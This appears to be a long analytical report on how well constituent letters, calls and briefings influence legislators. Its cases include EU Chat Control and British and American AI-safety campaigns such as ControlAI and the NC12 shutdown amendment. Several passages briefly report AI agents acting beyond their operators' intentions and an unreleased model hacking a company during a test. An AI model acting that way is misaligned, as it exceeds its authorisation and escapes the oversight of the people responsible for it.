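On 8 October, Justice Minister Stefanie Hubig said Germany would not agree to Denmark's plan. The leader of the Christian Democrats in parliament had already publicly opposed it, although the interior ministry still insisted that the government had no common position. Smalley reports in *Denmark reportedly withdraws Chat Control proposal following controversy* that the plan failed because of Germany's refusal. One of Denmark's own governing parties later also came to oppose compulsory scanning, and the Danish minister dropped it (doi.dk's *Dansk forslag om digital børnebeskyttelse droppet efter tysk kritik*).

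Joachim credits citizens with changing several governments' positions, and Jungle World also describes the German government as giving way to pressure. But Germany had helped block the same law a year earlier, and Hubig said she had been objecting within the government for months. Signal, an encrypted messaging service, was also threatening to leave Europe. The interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, had seemed open to the Danish plan, and the letters probably helped his opponents win an argument already under way in the coalition. Steiner's column is an opinion piece by a critic of the plan, but officials' surprise is fairly good evidence that they learned something new from the letters about how much people cared.

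On 26 November 2025, governments agreed on a negotiating position that did not require scanning on users' devices (Mozilla Foundation, *Tell the EU*). The dispute then shifted to voluntary scanning, which a temporary law allowed until April 2026. In March, Parliament voted to limit this scanning to suspects (Reuter 2026, *EU-Parlament stimmt gegen Massenüberwachung bei freiwilliger Chatkontrolle*). Parliament and the governments did not agree in time, and the law lapsed.

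In July, governments' attempt to revive it came back to Parliament. MEPs agreed by 331 to 304 to treat it as urgent. That Privacy Guy, a campaigner's blog, then published the voting records of the 415 MEPs who had not opposed this, including 73 who had missed the vote. MEPs later voted 314 to 276 against the revived law, but it passed because Parliament needed an absolute majority of 361 to reject the governments' text at that stage. Every MEP who stayed away therefore in effect helped the law. Patrick Breyer, a former MEP who campaigns against Chat Control, called the outcome a farce (Breyer (2026), in *EU Parliament greenlights Chat Control 1.0*). Breyer also reports that a proposal to restrict scanning to suspects identified by the judiciary failed for the same reason, although MEPs voted for it by 322 to 255.

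Parliament added an exemption for encrypted messages, and governments adopted the law on 23 July (Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026)). Companies may again scan unencrypted messages for known abuse images without any suspicion of wrongdoing, and analyse text for signs that someone intends to commit abuse (Dreyer (2026), in *EU Extends Voluntary Chat Control*).

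Negotiators were also working on a permanent law. In June, campaigners relaunched the email tool to target the MEPs in the talks, according to the forum post *Fightchatcontrol.eu*. When a round of talks failed in September, Breyer thanked civil society for its pressure and Parliament for standing firm (Breyer (2026), in *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update*). By late November, negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted messages, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Parliament wanted a judge to approve any scanning and limit it to particular targets, but the Commission and national governments disagreed (Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). Nearly 600 scientists objected to the governments' plans (Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*). The December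 talks also ended without agreement (Lekander (2026), in *EU’s Chat Control 2.0 talks over mass message scanning collapse*). Current EU rules allow companies to scan unencrypted messages until April 2028 but don't require it.

### When mass campaigns have worked

In 2018, opponents of a proposed EU copyright law flooded MEPs with emails. The law would in practice push sites such as YouTube to filter uploads. Its supporters urged colleagues not to give in to "spam campaigns" that they said American technology companies had funded (CREATe's *MEP’s email claims that Copyright Directive criticisms are “factually incorrect”* (2018)). That July, Parliament voted 318 to 278 against letting the text go straight to negotiations. It approved an amended version in September and passed the final law by 348 to 274 in March 2019.

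All the campaigns in the table made a clear request shortly before a decision. They differed in other ways:

| Campaign | Would inaction have given campaigners what they wanted? | Were the deciders undecided? | Who with power over the decision was on their side? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOPA and PIPA, 2012 | Yes | Many were | Some senators and, in part, the White House | Won |
| Net neutrality rules, 2014–15 | No | The chair was open to change | The president and two commissioners | Won |
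| Net neutrality repeal, 2017 | Yes | No | Only the FCC's minority | Lost |
| EU copyright, 2018–19 | Yes | Some were | A large minority of MEPs | Delayed the law, then lost |
| TikTok, 2024 | Yes | Few were | A small minority of the House | Lost |
| Chat Control, compulsory scanning, 2025 | Yes | The German government was split | The German justice minister | Won |
| Chat Control, temporary law, July 2026 | No | Some probably were | Most MEPs who voted | Lost |

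**Blocking a bill is easier than passing one**, because a bill has to survive every stage and its opponents need to win only once. This helps explain the outcomes of SOPA and the Danish plan. The 2015 net neutrality rules are an exception, since campaigners won new rules, but they needed only three votes on a commission whose chair belonged to a sympathetic president's party. The Big Ask, a British climate campaign, is another exception, since it helped get a major law through Parliament.

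The advantage also depends on what happens if nobody acts. When the temporary scanning law was about to expire in April 2026, its opponents could win by preventing a deal. In July the rules favoured the law, and its opponents lost despite getting more votes than its supporters.

**Undecided members are easier to move.** At least 55 of SOPA's new opponents had not previously taken a public position on it. On net neutrality, the parties had taken opposite sides, which made persuasion much harder, but campaigners still won the 2018 Senate vote because they needed only one more Republican. Members may also have made up their minds on an issue that doesn't divide the parties. Neither party had made saving TikTok its cause, but most members had already decided that ByteDance should sell the app. Even if AI is not a partisan issue, a campaign's chances therefore depend partly on how many members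 are undecided.

**Allies help most when they have a say in the decision.** Google helped greatly in the fight against SOPA, but supporters of the European copyright law cited American companies' involvement as a reason to ignore the mail. Joachim had no rich backers, and his side won in Germany with help from a justice minister who could block the plan from inside the government. Popular companies can bring an issue to millions of people, but legislators may then wonder whose opinion they are hearing.

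The companies with the largest audiences will often oppose strict AI rules. One of them could show its users a request to call Congress, as TikTok did. This would probably produce a lot of calls, but if the bill was about AI companies' power over the public, the calls might help the bill's supporters by demonstrating that power.

**A clear request near a vote gives members something to do.** This seems close to necessary for a sudden success like the campaign against SOPA, because members can only drop a bill that is before them. In February 1996, many American websites turned their pages black to protest against the Communications Decency Act, but Congress had already passed it. The Supreme Court later struck down its main restrictions. Timing alone achieves little, however. The Russian Wikipedia closed for a day on 10 July 2012 to protest against an internet restriction bill, and the Russian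 parliament adopted the bill the next day.

A campaign can also peak well before the decision it is meant to influence. In February 2014 American groups organised a day of protest against mass surveillance that produced roughly 90,000 calls and 190,000 emails to Congress. The USA Freedom Act, which limited the government's collection of phone records, passed 16 months later in a weaker form than many of them wanted. By then, part of an older surveillance law had expired and Congress had to decide what to do about it. Letters sent well before a vote may help prepare members for such a decision, but after 16 months nobody can say how much the calls and emails contributed.

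These four conditions are explanations found after the results were known, and with so few cases it is easy to find some that fit. The cases are also a biased sample, because people remember campaigns that won spectacularly or failed in an interesting way. Suppose 20 of 200 mass campaigns succeeded. If people remember half of the successes and one in twenty of the failures, they will remember ten successes and nine failures, and will think that more than half of such campaigns work when only 10% do.

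Famous campaigns are also unusually large. A legislator who changes position after hearing from thousands of angry constituents in a day may not notice fifty letters about AI spread over a year. The experiments in New Hampshire and Michigan are a better guide to small campaigns.

A fairer sample would include every appeal that one organisation sent its supporters over ten years, with the result of each. Even then, a high success rate for campaigns to block bills would prove little unless researchers also knew how often similar bills failed when nobody wrote. Most bills in Congress die without a mass campaign against them, so a group that opposed bills at random would appear to win most of the time.

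## Letters and briefings on AI risk in the British Parliament

Since late 2024, ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence, has approached British legislators through both staff meetings and emails from its supporters. It counts both, so its figures are the best available comparison between letters about AI risk and another way of reaching legislators.

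ControlAI's campaign began without any contacts in Parliament. About three staff wrote to MPs, members of the House of Lords, and members of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, offering a briefing on extinction risk. One of them first looked for people with an interest in AI, but found this slow and had more success writing to legislators cold. She kept writing to those who didn't reply, and some thanked her for it. García Martínez describes the method in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Staff asked the people they briefed to sign a public statement. ControlAI also offers the public an online tool for writing to their MPs.

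The short statement says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, and that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It calls for Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems. A member can therefore sign without personally predicting extinction or supporting a pause. Labour promised such regulation in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP who signs is asking the government to keep the party's promise.

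When the campaign began, the American congressman Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. ControlAI now invites constituents to call for a law prohibiting superintelligence, which goes further than the statement, so an MP can sign the statement and still refuse her constituents' request.

### What the emails and briefings achieved

By 5 May 2026, 125 legislators had signed, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. Staff had held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of the members who did not already support the campaign signed after a briefing. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list had sent more than 10,000 emails. These figures come from an assessment lgonza co-wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum. It estimates that emails alone led 5 to 10 legislators to sign.

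On those figures, emails account for 4% to 8% of the signatures, or one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. If each email took five minutes, supporters spent 80 to 170 hours per signature. Three full-time staff would have worked about 7,000 hours over the 16 months, or roughly 60 hours for each of the other signatures. The emails may still have been good value for the campaign, because it has to pay its staff but not its supporters.

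Comparing the two methods by their share of signatures is also slightly biased against letters, because nearly half of the Westminster signatories are peers, who have no constituents. Only about 80 of the 125 signatories have constituents who could write to them.

The estimate of 5 to 10 also leaves out any letters that helped to win a meeting. Suppose an MP ignores two invitations from ControlAI, receives six letters from constituents, then accepts a third invitation and signs. Her signature would be attributed to the briefing, although she might not have agreed to it without the letters. Letters may also have influenced some legislators who signed without a meeting. If 48.5% of 160 meetings led to a signature, about 78 legislators signed after a meeting and more than 40 signed in some other way, such as by replying to an email from staff.

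The share of people who signed after a briefing rose over time, possibly because letters helped. In May 2025, after about 70 briefings, García Martínez said one in three had signed. The overall rate reached 48.5% after 160 meetings, so about 60% of those briefed later must have signed, if ControlAI counted the same way throughout. Supporters' emails increased mainly in the second half of 2025. But by then staff had also practised their pitch, AI was in the news more, and staff could show each new member a longer list of colleagues who had signed.

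Without a comparison group, we can't separate these explanations. We also can't infer from the 48.5% how a typical MP would respond, because people who attend a 45-minute briefing on AI are probably more interested in it, or more worried, than those who don't. One signatory, Viscount Camrose, used to be the minister for AI. If every MP had to attend the same briefing, the share who signed would probably be much lower.

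ControlAI could test whether letters make MPs more likely to accept a briefing. It could choose 300 of 600 MPs at random, ask supporters to write to those 300, and then invite all 600 to a briefing. If letters raised the share who accepted from 10% to 18%, the experiment would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting the increase.

ControlAI publicizes a much larger number of messages. Its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), reports that more than 30,000 people in the United States and Britain used its tools to send legislators over 160,000 messages between December 2024 and January 2026, or about five per person. Americans can write to two senators and a representative at once, while British voters have only one MP, and some people write more than once.

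The number of senders is a better measure of how many people are worried than the number of messages, because five messages from one person are evidence of only one worried person. Dividing all the messages by the writing rate would overstate the number of worried people fivefold. Most of the messages must have been American, since British subscribers had sent only somewhat more than 10,000 by the following May. Spread evenly over 650 MPs, that is about 15 each in more than a year, which few offices would notice unless several arrived together.

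### Polls and newspapers as evidence of concern

ControlAI's García Martínez brought polls and press articles to her briefings, rather than relying on letters to show members that the public cared. She had found that parliamentarians engage more with a subject when they see that it matters to the public and their constituents. In a YouGov poll for ControlAI, 79% of people in Britain supported creating an AI regulator and 87% wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before releasing them. Members generally responded well to the poll, but the articles seem to have been even more popular, since members often asked to keep them.

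But a national poll doesn't show an MP whether the issue would affect anyone's vote in her constituency, and press articles show only that editors expect readers to be interested. A few personal letters from constituents could give her that local information.

Another advantage of briefings is that staff can answer questions. García Martínez estimates that 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", and one parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous. In a meeting she could ask whether boards always prevent harm. Someone who writes a letter doesn't learn what the objection was and usually gets a stock reply.

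### How the campaign compares with eight others

In the same assessment, lgonza and the co-author compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and call its work in Parliament "among the fastest and most resource-efficient" of those they found. They also recommend giving ControlAI more money. They disclose a conflict of interest because they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that works with ControlAI. ControlAI also had the chance to comment on the draft.

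The assessment includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures, which makes ControlAI's recruitment look faster than it would if only MPs were counted. The table below includes only MPs, and covers the campaigns that recruited them by name and have usable figures. The ControlAI figure is an estimate that treats half of the 93 Westminster signatories as MPs.

| Campaign | Main method | MPs who signed | Period | MPs per year |
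|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, from 2024 | Briefings | About 46 | 16 months | 35 |
| Zero Hour, from 2020 | Constituent pressure | 192 | 5½ years | 35 |
| People's Pledge, from 2011 | Public pressure and local referendums | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask, from 2005 | Mass letter-writing | 412 | 3½ years | 118 |

By this measure ControlAI was no faster than Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill. Zero Hour relied on constituents and had one or two people working on Parliament, compared with ControlAI's three. This is some evidence that letters work, but Zero Hour's subject was familiar, and Parliament had already declared a climate emergency. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, had rich and well-connected leaders and a sympathetic press.

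The other five campaigns are harder to compare. The Conservative Environment Network took 15 years to attract more than 130 MPs, who only had to agree with some broad principles. A pledge by the Palestine Solidarity Campaign won 1,152 signatures in two months, but from local councillors rather than MPs. All eight campaigns were well known and fairly successful, so they are a demanding standard for ControlAI.

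The Big Ask is the best British example of what letters can do. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, launched the campaign with the singer Thom Yorke in May 2005 to demand a law requiring governments to cut greenhouse gas emissions. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs (64% of the Commons) signed an early day motion, which lets MPs show support for a proposal but almost never leads to a debate. The government announced a Climate Change Bill 18 months after the launch, and it became law in November 2008.

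The Big Ask's success is weak evidence of what 15 emails per MP from ControlAI's supporters can do. Letters were only part of that campaign. More than 100 organisations joined the coalition behind it, most politicians already accepted that climate change was a problem, and the Conservative leader David Cameron had called for a bill before the government announced one. Labour and the Conservatives were competing to look greener, so the government had little to lose by giving way to the letters. About 310 people per MP also wrote letters for the Big Ask, some twenty times the number of emails per MP that ControlAI's supporters have sent.

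### From signatures to legislation

The first visible results of ControlAI's campaign were two debates in the House of Lords. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax, who had signed the statement, asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI controllable. He cited a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, about AI systems that might evade human control (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Three weeks later Lord Hunt led a debate on a moratorium on superintelligence, in which he thanked ControlAI and said he was "no Luddite". Peers have no constituents, so briefings are a more likely cause of these debates than letters.

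In March, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and another signatory, proposed an amendment to a government bill on cyber security. New clause 12, or NC12, was drafted with ControlAI's help and had the support of 11 MPs from three parties. The full text is in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). It would have let ministers make regulations giving themselves the power to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency. A minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

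- something had compromised the security or operation of an important computer network;
- an AI system had caused the problem or contributed to it;
- the result was a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe harm to human life.

The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown. Data centre operators would have had to install the equipment to carry out such an order and practise using it. The clause mentions superintelligence only near the end, among the possible causes of an emergency that ministers would have had to report on every six months. The clause was modest compared with a ban on superintelligence.

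The Commons debated NC12 on 16 June alongside about twenty other new clauses. MPs voted on only three proposed changes that day, not including NC12, and rejected all three, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The bill then passed its third reading. A vote on NC12 would probably have achieved little. The most popular of the three proposals lost by 162 votes to 246, and the least popular won 77 votes, more than NC12 would have received if its supporters had been the MPs who had signed ControlAI's statement.

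Sobel went further on 8 September, when he introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. ControlAI drafted it, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government refused to back the bill. The request had fewer supporters than the milder statement, which 93 people at Westminster had signed by May. Some of the difference may reflect who was available to sign, but it is consistent with the suspicion that some of the campaign's supporters do not support a ban.

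The bill was due for its second reading on 13 November. If such a bill lacks government support and time runs out before MPs can debate it, a single MP's objection is usually enough to stop it. The bill had not become law by early December.

The government's own plans don't match what the signatories asked for either. In July a minister told the Lords that a "regulation for growth Bill" would help Britain take the opportunities of AI (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On 28 September, in reply to a question about superintelligence, the government said that existing regulators would regulate most AI systems where people use them (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That approach can cover a hospital's diagnostic software, but it gives nobody clear responsibility for a dangerous system that a company is still developing.

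On 30 November, Burnham warned that AI could develop faster than humans can control it (PoliticsHome, *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It*, 2026). Campaigners had been telling MPs much the same for two years, and ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office before he took over. But over the summer, several AI agents had acted beyond their operators' intentions, and these incidents, which made headlines, could explain his warning without any campaign.

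Signatures from backbench MPs and peers have had little effect on the law so far, which is unsurprising because the British government usually has a majority in the Commons and controls most of its time. Companies that lobby on AI concentrate on ministers. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. lgonza notes that meeting companies is part of a minister's job and that these figures are not directly comparable with briefings for MPs. The figures still suggest that letters to MPs will matter most if MPs pass them on to ministers or threaten to vote against the government.

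### A letter to Google, and hearings in Canada

PauseAI's British branch has tried pressuring a company instead. In August 2025 it published an open letter in which 60 parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking a safety promise. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google had committed to being open about how it tested its models for severe risks. But when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it didn't publish a safety report until weeks later.

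This request was easier for parliamentarians to grant than a new law. They could embarrass Google by adding their names, and they could think the company should keep its word without believing that AI might cause extinction. The list of names doesn't show how many signed because constituents had asked them to. PauseAI's staff also contributed through their arguments, regardless of their numbers, when they helped an MP prepare for a debate on AI safety that December. The MP thanked them in the opening speech (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

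ControlAI has also briefed legislators in Canada, where one staff member met about 100 of them in nine months. Miotti says this work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence, where he and other critics of the technology gave evidence. That is ControlAI's own claim, and committees can have several reasons for holding hearings. ControlAI's published count of constituents' messages covers only the United States and Britain, so the Canadian hearings are not evidence that letters change legislators' positions.

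### Should letters lead with extinction?

Campaigners disagree about whether people should write about extinction at all or start with more visible harms. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a research organisation that studies protest and campaigning, published a randomised trial that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about various harms from AI. Extinction scored lowest, at 14 on an index where environmental harm scored 100 and job losses 58. A group that leads with extinction will therefore probably recruit fewer people to write.

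ControlAI's experience with legislators suggests the opposite. People warned its staff that no legislator would sign such a strongly worded statement, but many signed. García Martínez found that it mattered who made the claim. She expected that if she said AI posed an extinction risk, members would ask how and doubt that she was qualified to answer. So she showed them the 2023 statement by AI scientists and company heads and watched them read the names. One remarked, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." Constituents can cite the same statement in their letters.

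Both findings can be right, because one is about recruiting members of the public and the other is about persuading legislators who had agreed to a meeting. Neither finding comes from a test of letters. A legislator who opens a letter about extinction from a stranger may stop reading, and nobody is there to explain it.

Another objection to the extinction message is that it distracts people from harms AI is already causing. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about catastrophic risks, about immediate harms or about benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. They remained more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

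That is good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about both, but weaker evidence about Parliament, where time is short. An MP with one question for the prime minister has to choose between extinction and deepfakes, even if she is equally worried about both. The experiments also measured what people thought soon after reading a headline, so they can't rule out that years of campaigning about extinction would have a different effect.

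Leading with a more popular harm has its own drawback, because it changes what MPs learn from the letters. If a campaign recruits parents by talking about chatbots that harm teenagers, their MP will learn that parents are worried about chatbots. She may then support age limits, which would be a reasonable response to the letters but would do nothing about superintelligence. García Martínez also argues on moral grounds that people who believe humanity is in danger do not help legislators by hiding that belief.

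The incidents of summer 2026 may offer a way round this problem. In *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister told Parliament that OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute had reported cases in which agents took consequential actions their operators had not intended. A constituent could start with one of these cases, ask her MP to support emergency powers like those in NC12, and then say that she fears something much worse. Her example would be recent and concrete but still about losing control of AI, and the MP could check it against the minister's statement.

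## Letters and calls about AI to the US Congress

Unlike British campaigners, who want Parliament to pass a new law, the largest American campaign on AI in 2025 asked Congress to leave existing state laws alone. In May, the House narrowly passed President Trump's tax and spending bill, which would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reports that this moratorium, a form of preemption, was the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies. Supporters argued that fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies in their race with China. Opponents objected that Congress had passed almost nothing to replace the state laws.

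Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, was the moratorium's main champion in the Senate. A budget bill has to be about money, so he made the ban a condition of federal grants. That created more opposition. Advocacy groups warned that states with AI laws could lose their share of $42 billion for broadband and $500 million for AI (Axios, 2025). Over the last weekend in June, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and a leading critic, agreed with Cruz to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some state laws. She abandoned the deal on Monday evening, and early on Tuesday, 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

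Many kinds of people had pressed for this:

- 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general, according to Inside Privacy;
- 260 state legislators, from all 50 states, who signed a joint letter;
- more than 140 organisations in a coalition that Demand Progress, a technology policy group, brought together;
- parents' groups such as Mothers Against Media Addiction, which supported a petition with more than 60,000 signers, as Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025) announced two weeks before the vote;
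- the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and some of the most conservative House Republicans;
- people who phoned their senators, many of them after hearing Steve Bannon's podcast.

### What the callers can take credit for

On the Monday, the conservative activist Mike Davis went on Bannon's show and told viewers to call their senators and reject "AI amnesty" for technology companies. Nguyen reports in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* that Davis said afterwards that "3,000 people made 9,000 contacts with their home state senators". This is an organiser's own figure, and it averages only 90 contacts per senator. If the 3,000 people were spread across the states in proportion to population, about 60 were in Tennessee and 12 in Maine, whose Republican senator, Susan Collins, provided the decisive vote.

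Republican staffers and conservative technology lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible for the result. But the two men also worked in private. Davis urged Trump's staff to keep the president out of the debate, and Trump never issued the statement of support that senators expected at about one in the morning. Republicans who might have voted for the moratorium out of loyalty to him no longer had that reason. Nobody can separate the effect of the calls from that of Trump's silence.

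Bannon says he phoned Blackburn that morning and promised that his audience would make as many calls as she needed. Her office denies that he persuaded her to leave the deal. Even if his account is right, she had disliked the moratorium from the start, so the calls would have given her political cover rather than changed her mind.

The margin of 99 to 1 also makes the campaign look more persuasive than it was. Opponents needed 51 votes, which meant all 47 members of the Democratic caucus and four Republicans. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reports that Blackburn, Rand Paul and Josh Hawley had already asked the Senate's Republican leader to remove the provision before the final day. Collins was the fourth Republican. Once she joined them, the moratorium was almost certain to fail, and the other Republicans, including Cruz, had little reason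 to support it publicly. The last day's calls could therefore have decided the outcome only by helping to bring back Blackburn or win over Collins. Earlier calls and petitions may have had more effect, but there is no similar record of how senators responded to them.

In public, senators gave explanations other than constituents' letters and calls. IAPP reports that Blackburn said the moratorium compromise did not protect those who needed it most, and complained in a floor speech that states had passed AI laws while Congress had not. Cruz blamed "outside interests", according to Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025), which could mean the callers, the advocacy groups or both. In the House, Marjorie Taylor Greene had threatened to vote against the whole bill, saying that the moratorium violated states' rights and that nobody knew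 what AI would be capable of in ten years.

The best evidence that ordinary people's letters mattered is indirect. The state legislators told Congress in their joint letter that they were hearing from constituents about online harms and the effects of AI (*Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* lists the letter's main points). A constituent's letter to a state legislator about a chatbot may therefore have reached Washington through someone a senator knew. State legislators also had their own reason to object, since the moratorium would have taken power away from them. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the moratorium's defeat as a collapse of support within the majority party, and points to the Republican governors and the House Freedom Caucus. A senator whose governor opposed the moratorium would have found it hard to support even without calls from constituents.

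The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that the American Innovators Network, a pro-technology group that supported the moratorium, also used targeted emails, calls and texts. Because both sides used these methods, the methods alone are less likely to explain who won.

Senate procedure helped the moratorium's opponents. Opponents of preemption usually win if Congress does nothing, but the moratorium was already in a bill that Trump wanted passed by 4 July, so they needed a vote to remove it. Senate leaders can prevent such a vote on most bills, but this was a budget bill, on which any senator can force votes on an unlimited number of amendments.

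### Preemption after the vote

Five months later, Republican leaders tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill. Other Republicans objected, and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said supporters were "looking at other places" to pass it (Belanger, 2025, *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*). On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead. The order required the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money.

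Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) had pointed out that such an order would be much weaker than a law. But it was also much harder for letter-writers to stop, because Congress doesn't vote on executive orders. Colorado had passed a broad AI law in 2024, and both the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law. A privacy group quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) said the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements. People who had helped defeat preemption twice in Congress could still lose the state laws they were defending.

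The next attempt in Congress was a bipartisan draft, published on 4 June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would preempt state laws on the development of AI models for three years. One safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered it the best federal framework yet proposed for the safety of the most advanced models, but thought the preemption made it harmful overall (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026). An office that records letters only as "pro" or "con" could not log one that took his position.

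Before the draft appeared, more than 3,800 Massachusetts voters had signed a petition asking Trahan not to cosponsor preemption, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the groups behind the petition. Trahan cosponsored preemption anyway. Two weeks later, 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to oppose the draft (Office of State Sen. Michael Moore, *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, 2026).

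Obernolte and Trahan also have a bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers concerning openness about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan instead called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law stricter than the federal one.

The election is the simplest explanation for her change. The petition came earlier and didn't stop the draft. Between the petition and her change, state legislators objected and her party won the House, so from January she would need to make fewer concessions to Republicans. She may still have learned from the petition where to use that freedom.

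So far, no federal law preempts state AI laws. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as preempted wherever they conflict with federal rules. The Justice Department's task force can also still sue states over their AI laws.

### The letters of 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the federal government to prepare to slow AI development. A week earlier, news had broken that an unreleased OpenAI model had hacked a large technology company during a test. AI-safety campaigners urged Americans to write to Congress immediately, so that legislators would hear the same message from experts, voters and the news.

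This was sensible if letters work by drawing attention to a subject, but it made it harder for a member to tell whether constituents had a lasting concern or were reacting to the news.

The employees' letter was a different kind of evidence from constituents' letters, because people who build AI systems know something about whether the worry is justified and could lose money in a slowdown. They would lose less than it seems, though, because a government that slowed every company at once would not put any of them behind its rivals.

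In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI also warned that AI was developing faster than anyone could control it. Trump dismissed the warnings as a "conspiracy", while Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* (2026) described criticism of Congress for ignoring them. Organisations that had never specialised in AI now asked their supporters to act. 5 Calls, which gives people telephone numbers and scripts for calling Congress, published 5 Calls' *Demand Federal Regulation of AI*, a script that tells callers to choose between one and three of these requests:

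- support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act;
- support the AI Kill Switch Act;
- demand oversight of data centres' use of land, water and energy;
- push for a special congressional committee on AI;
- demand openness about the Trump administration's dealings with China on AI;
- hold hearings on AI systems that have escaped their safeguards.

Callers who follow the script's instructions can make 41 combinations of requests, and 14 of those mention neither bill. Those who leave a voicemail are also asked to give their full street address so that the office will count the call.

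On 30 September someone named Kelly turned the script into a Resistbot petition, *Push for congressional regulation of AI*. It makes all six requests at once and still contains an "(and)" left over from the telephone version. Software that detects repeated text would easily identify it as a form letter.

In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that AI-safety groups were also recruiting popular science and technology video-makers to reach new audiences. ControlAI credits such videos with expanding its reach, and says it has now helped people send more than 195,000 messages to officials. That would be about 39,000 people if each still sends five messages.

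### Setting the totals against a district

The House has no shared count of its mail, so the campaigners' own totals are the main evidence of how many people took part. The table divides each total evenly among the relevant House districts and assumes 600,000 adults per district. All the totals except the last are rounded minimums or an organiser's estimate.

| Drive | Reported by | People | Average per district | Share of adults |
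|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petition against the moratorium, by mid-June 2025 | Common Sense Media | 60,000 | 138 | 1 in 4,400 |
| Campaigns about "reckless AI policies", by July 2025 | Demand Progress | 100,000 | 230 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Calls after Bannon's show, June 2025 | Nguyen | 3,000 | 7 | 1 in 87,000 |
| Petition to House Democrats' AI commission | Americans for Responsible Innovation | 25,000 | 57 | 1 in 10,000 |
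| Massachusetts petition to Trahan, 2026 | Americans for Responsible Innovation | 3,800 | 422 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Petition based on the 5 Calls script, autumn 2026 | Resistbot | 686 | Under 2 | 1 in 380,000 |

Some organisations ran several of these drives, so many people probably signed more than one petition and the totals can't be added together.

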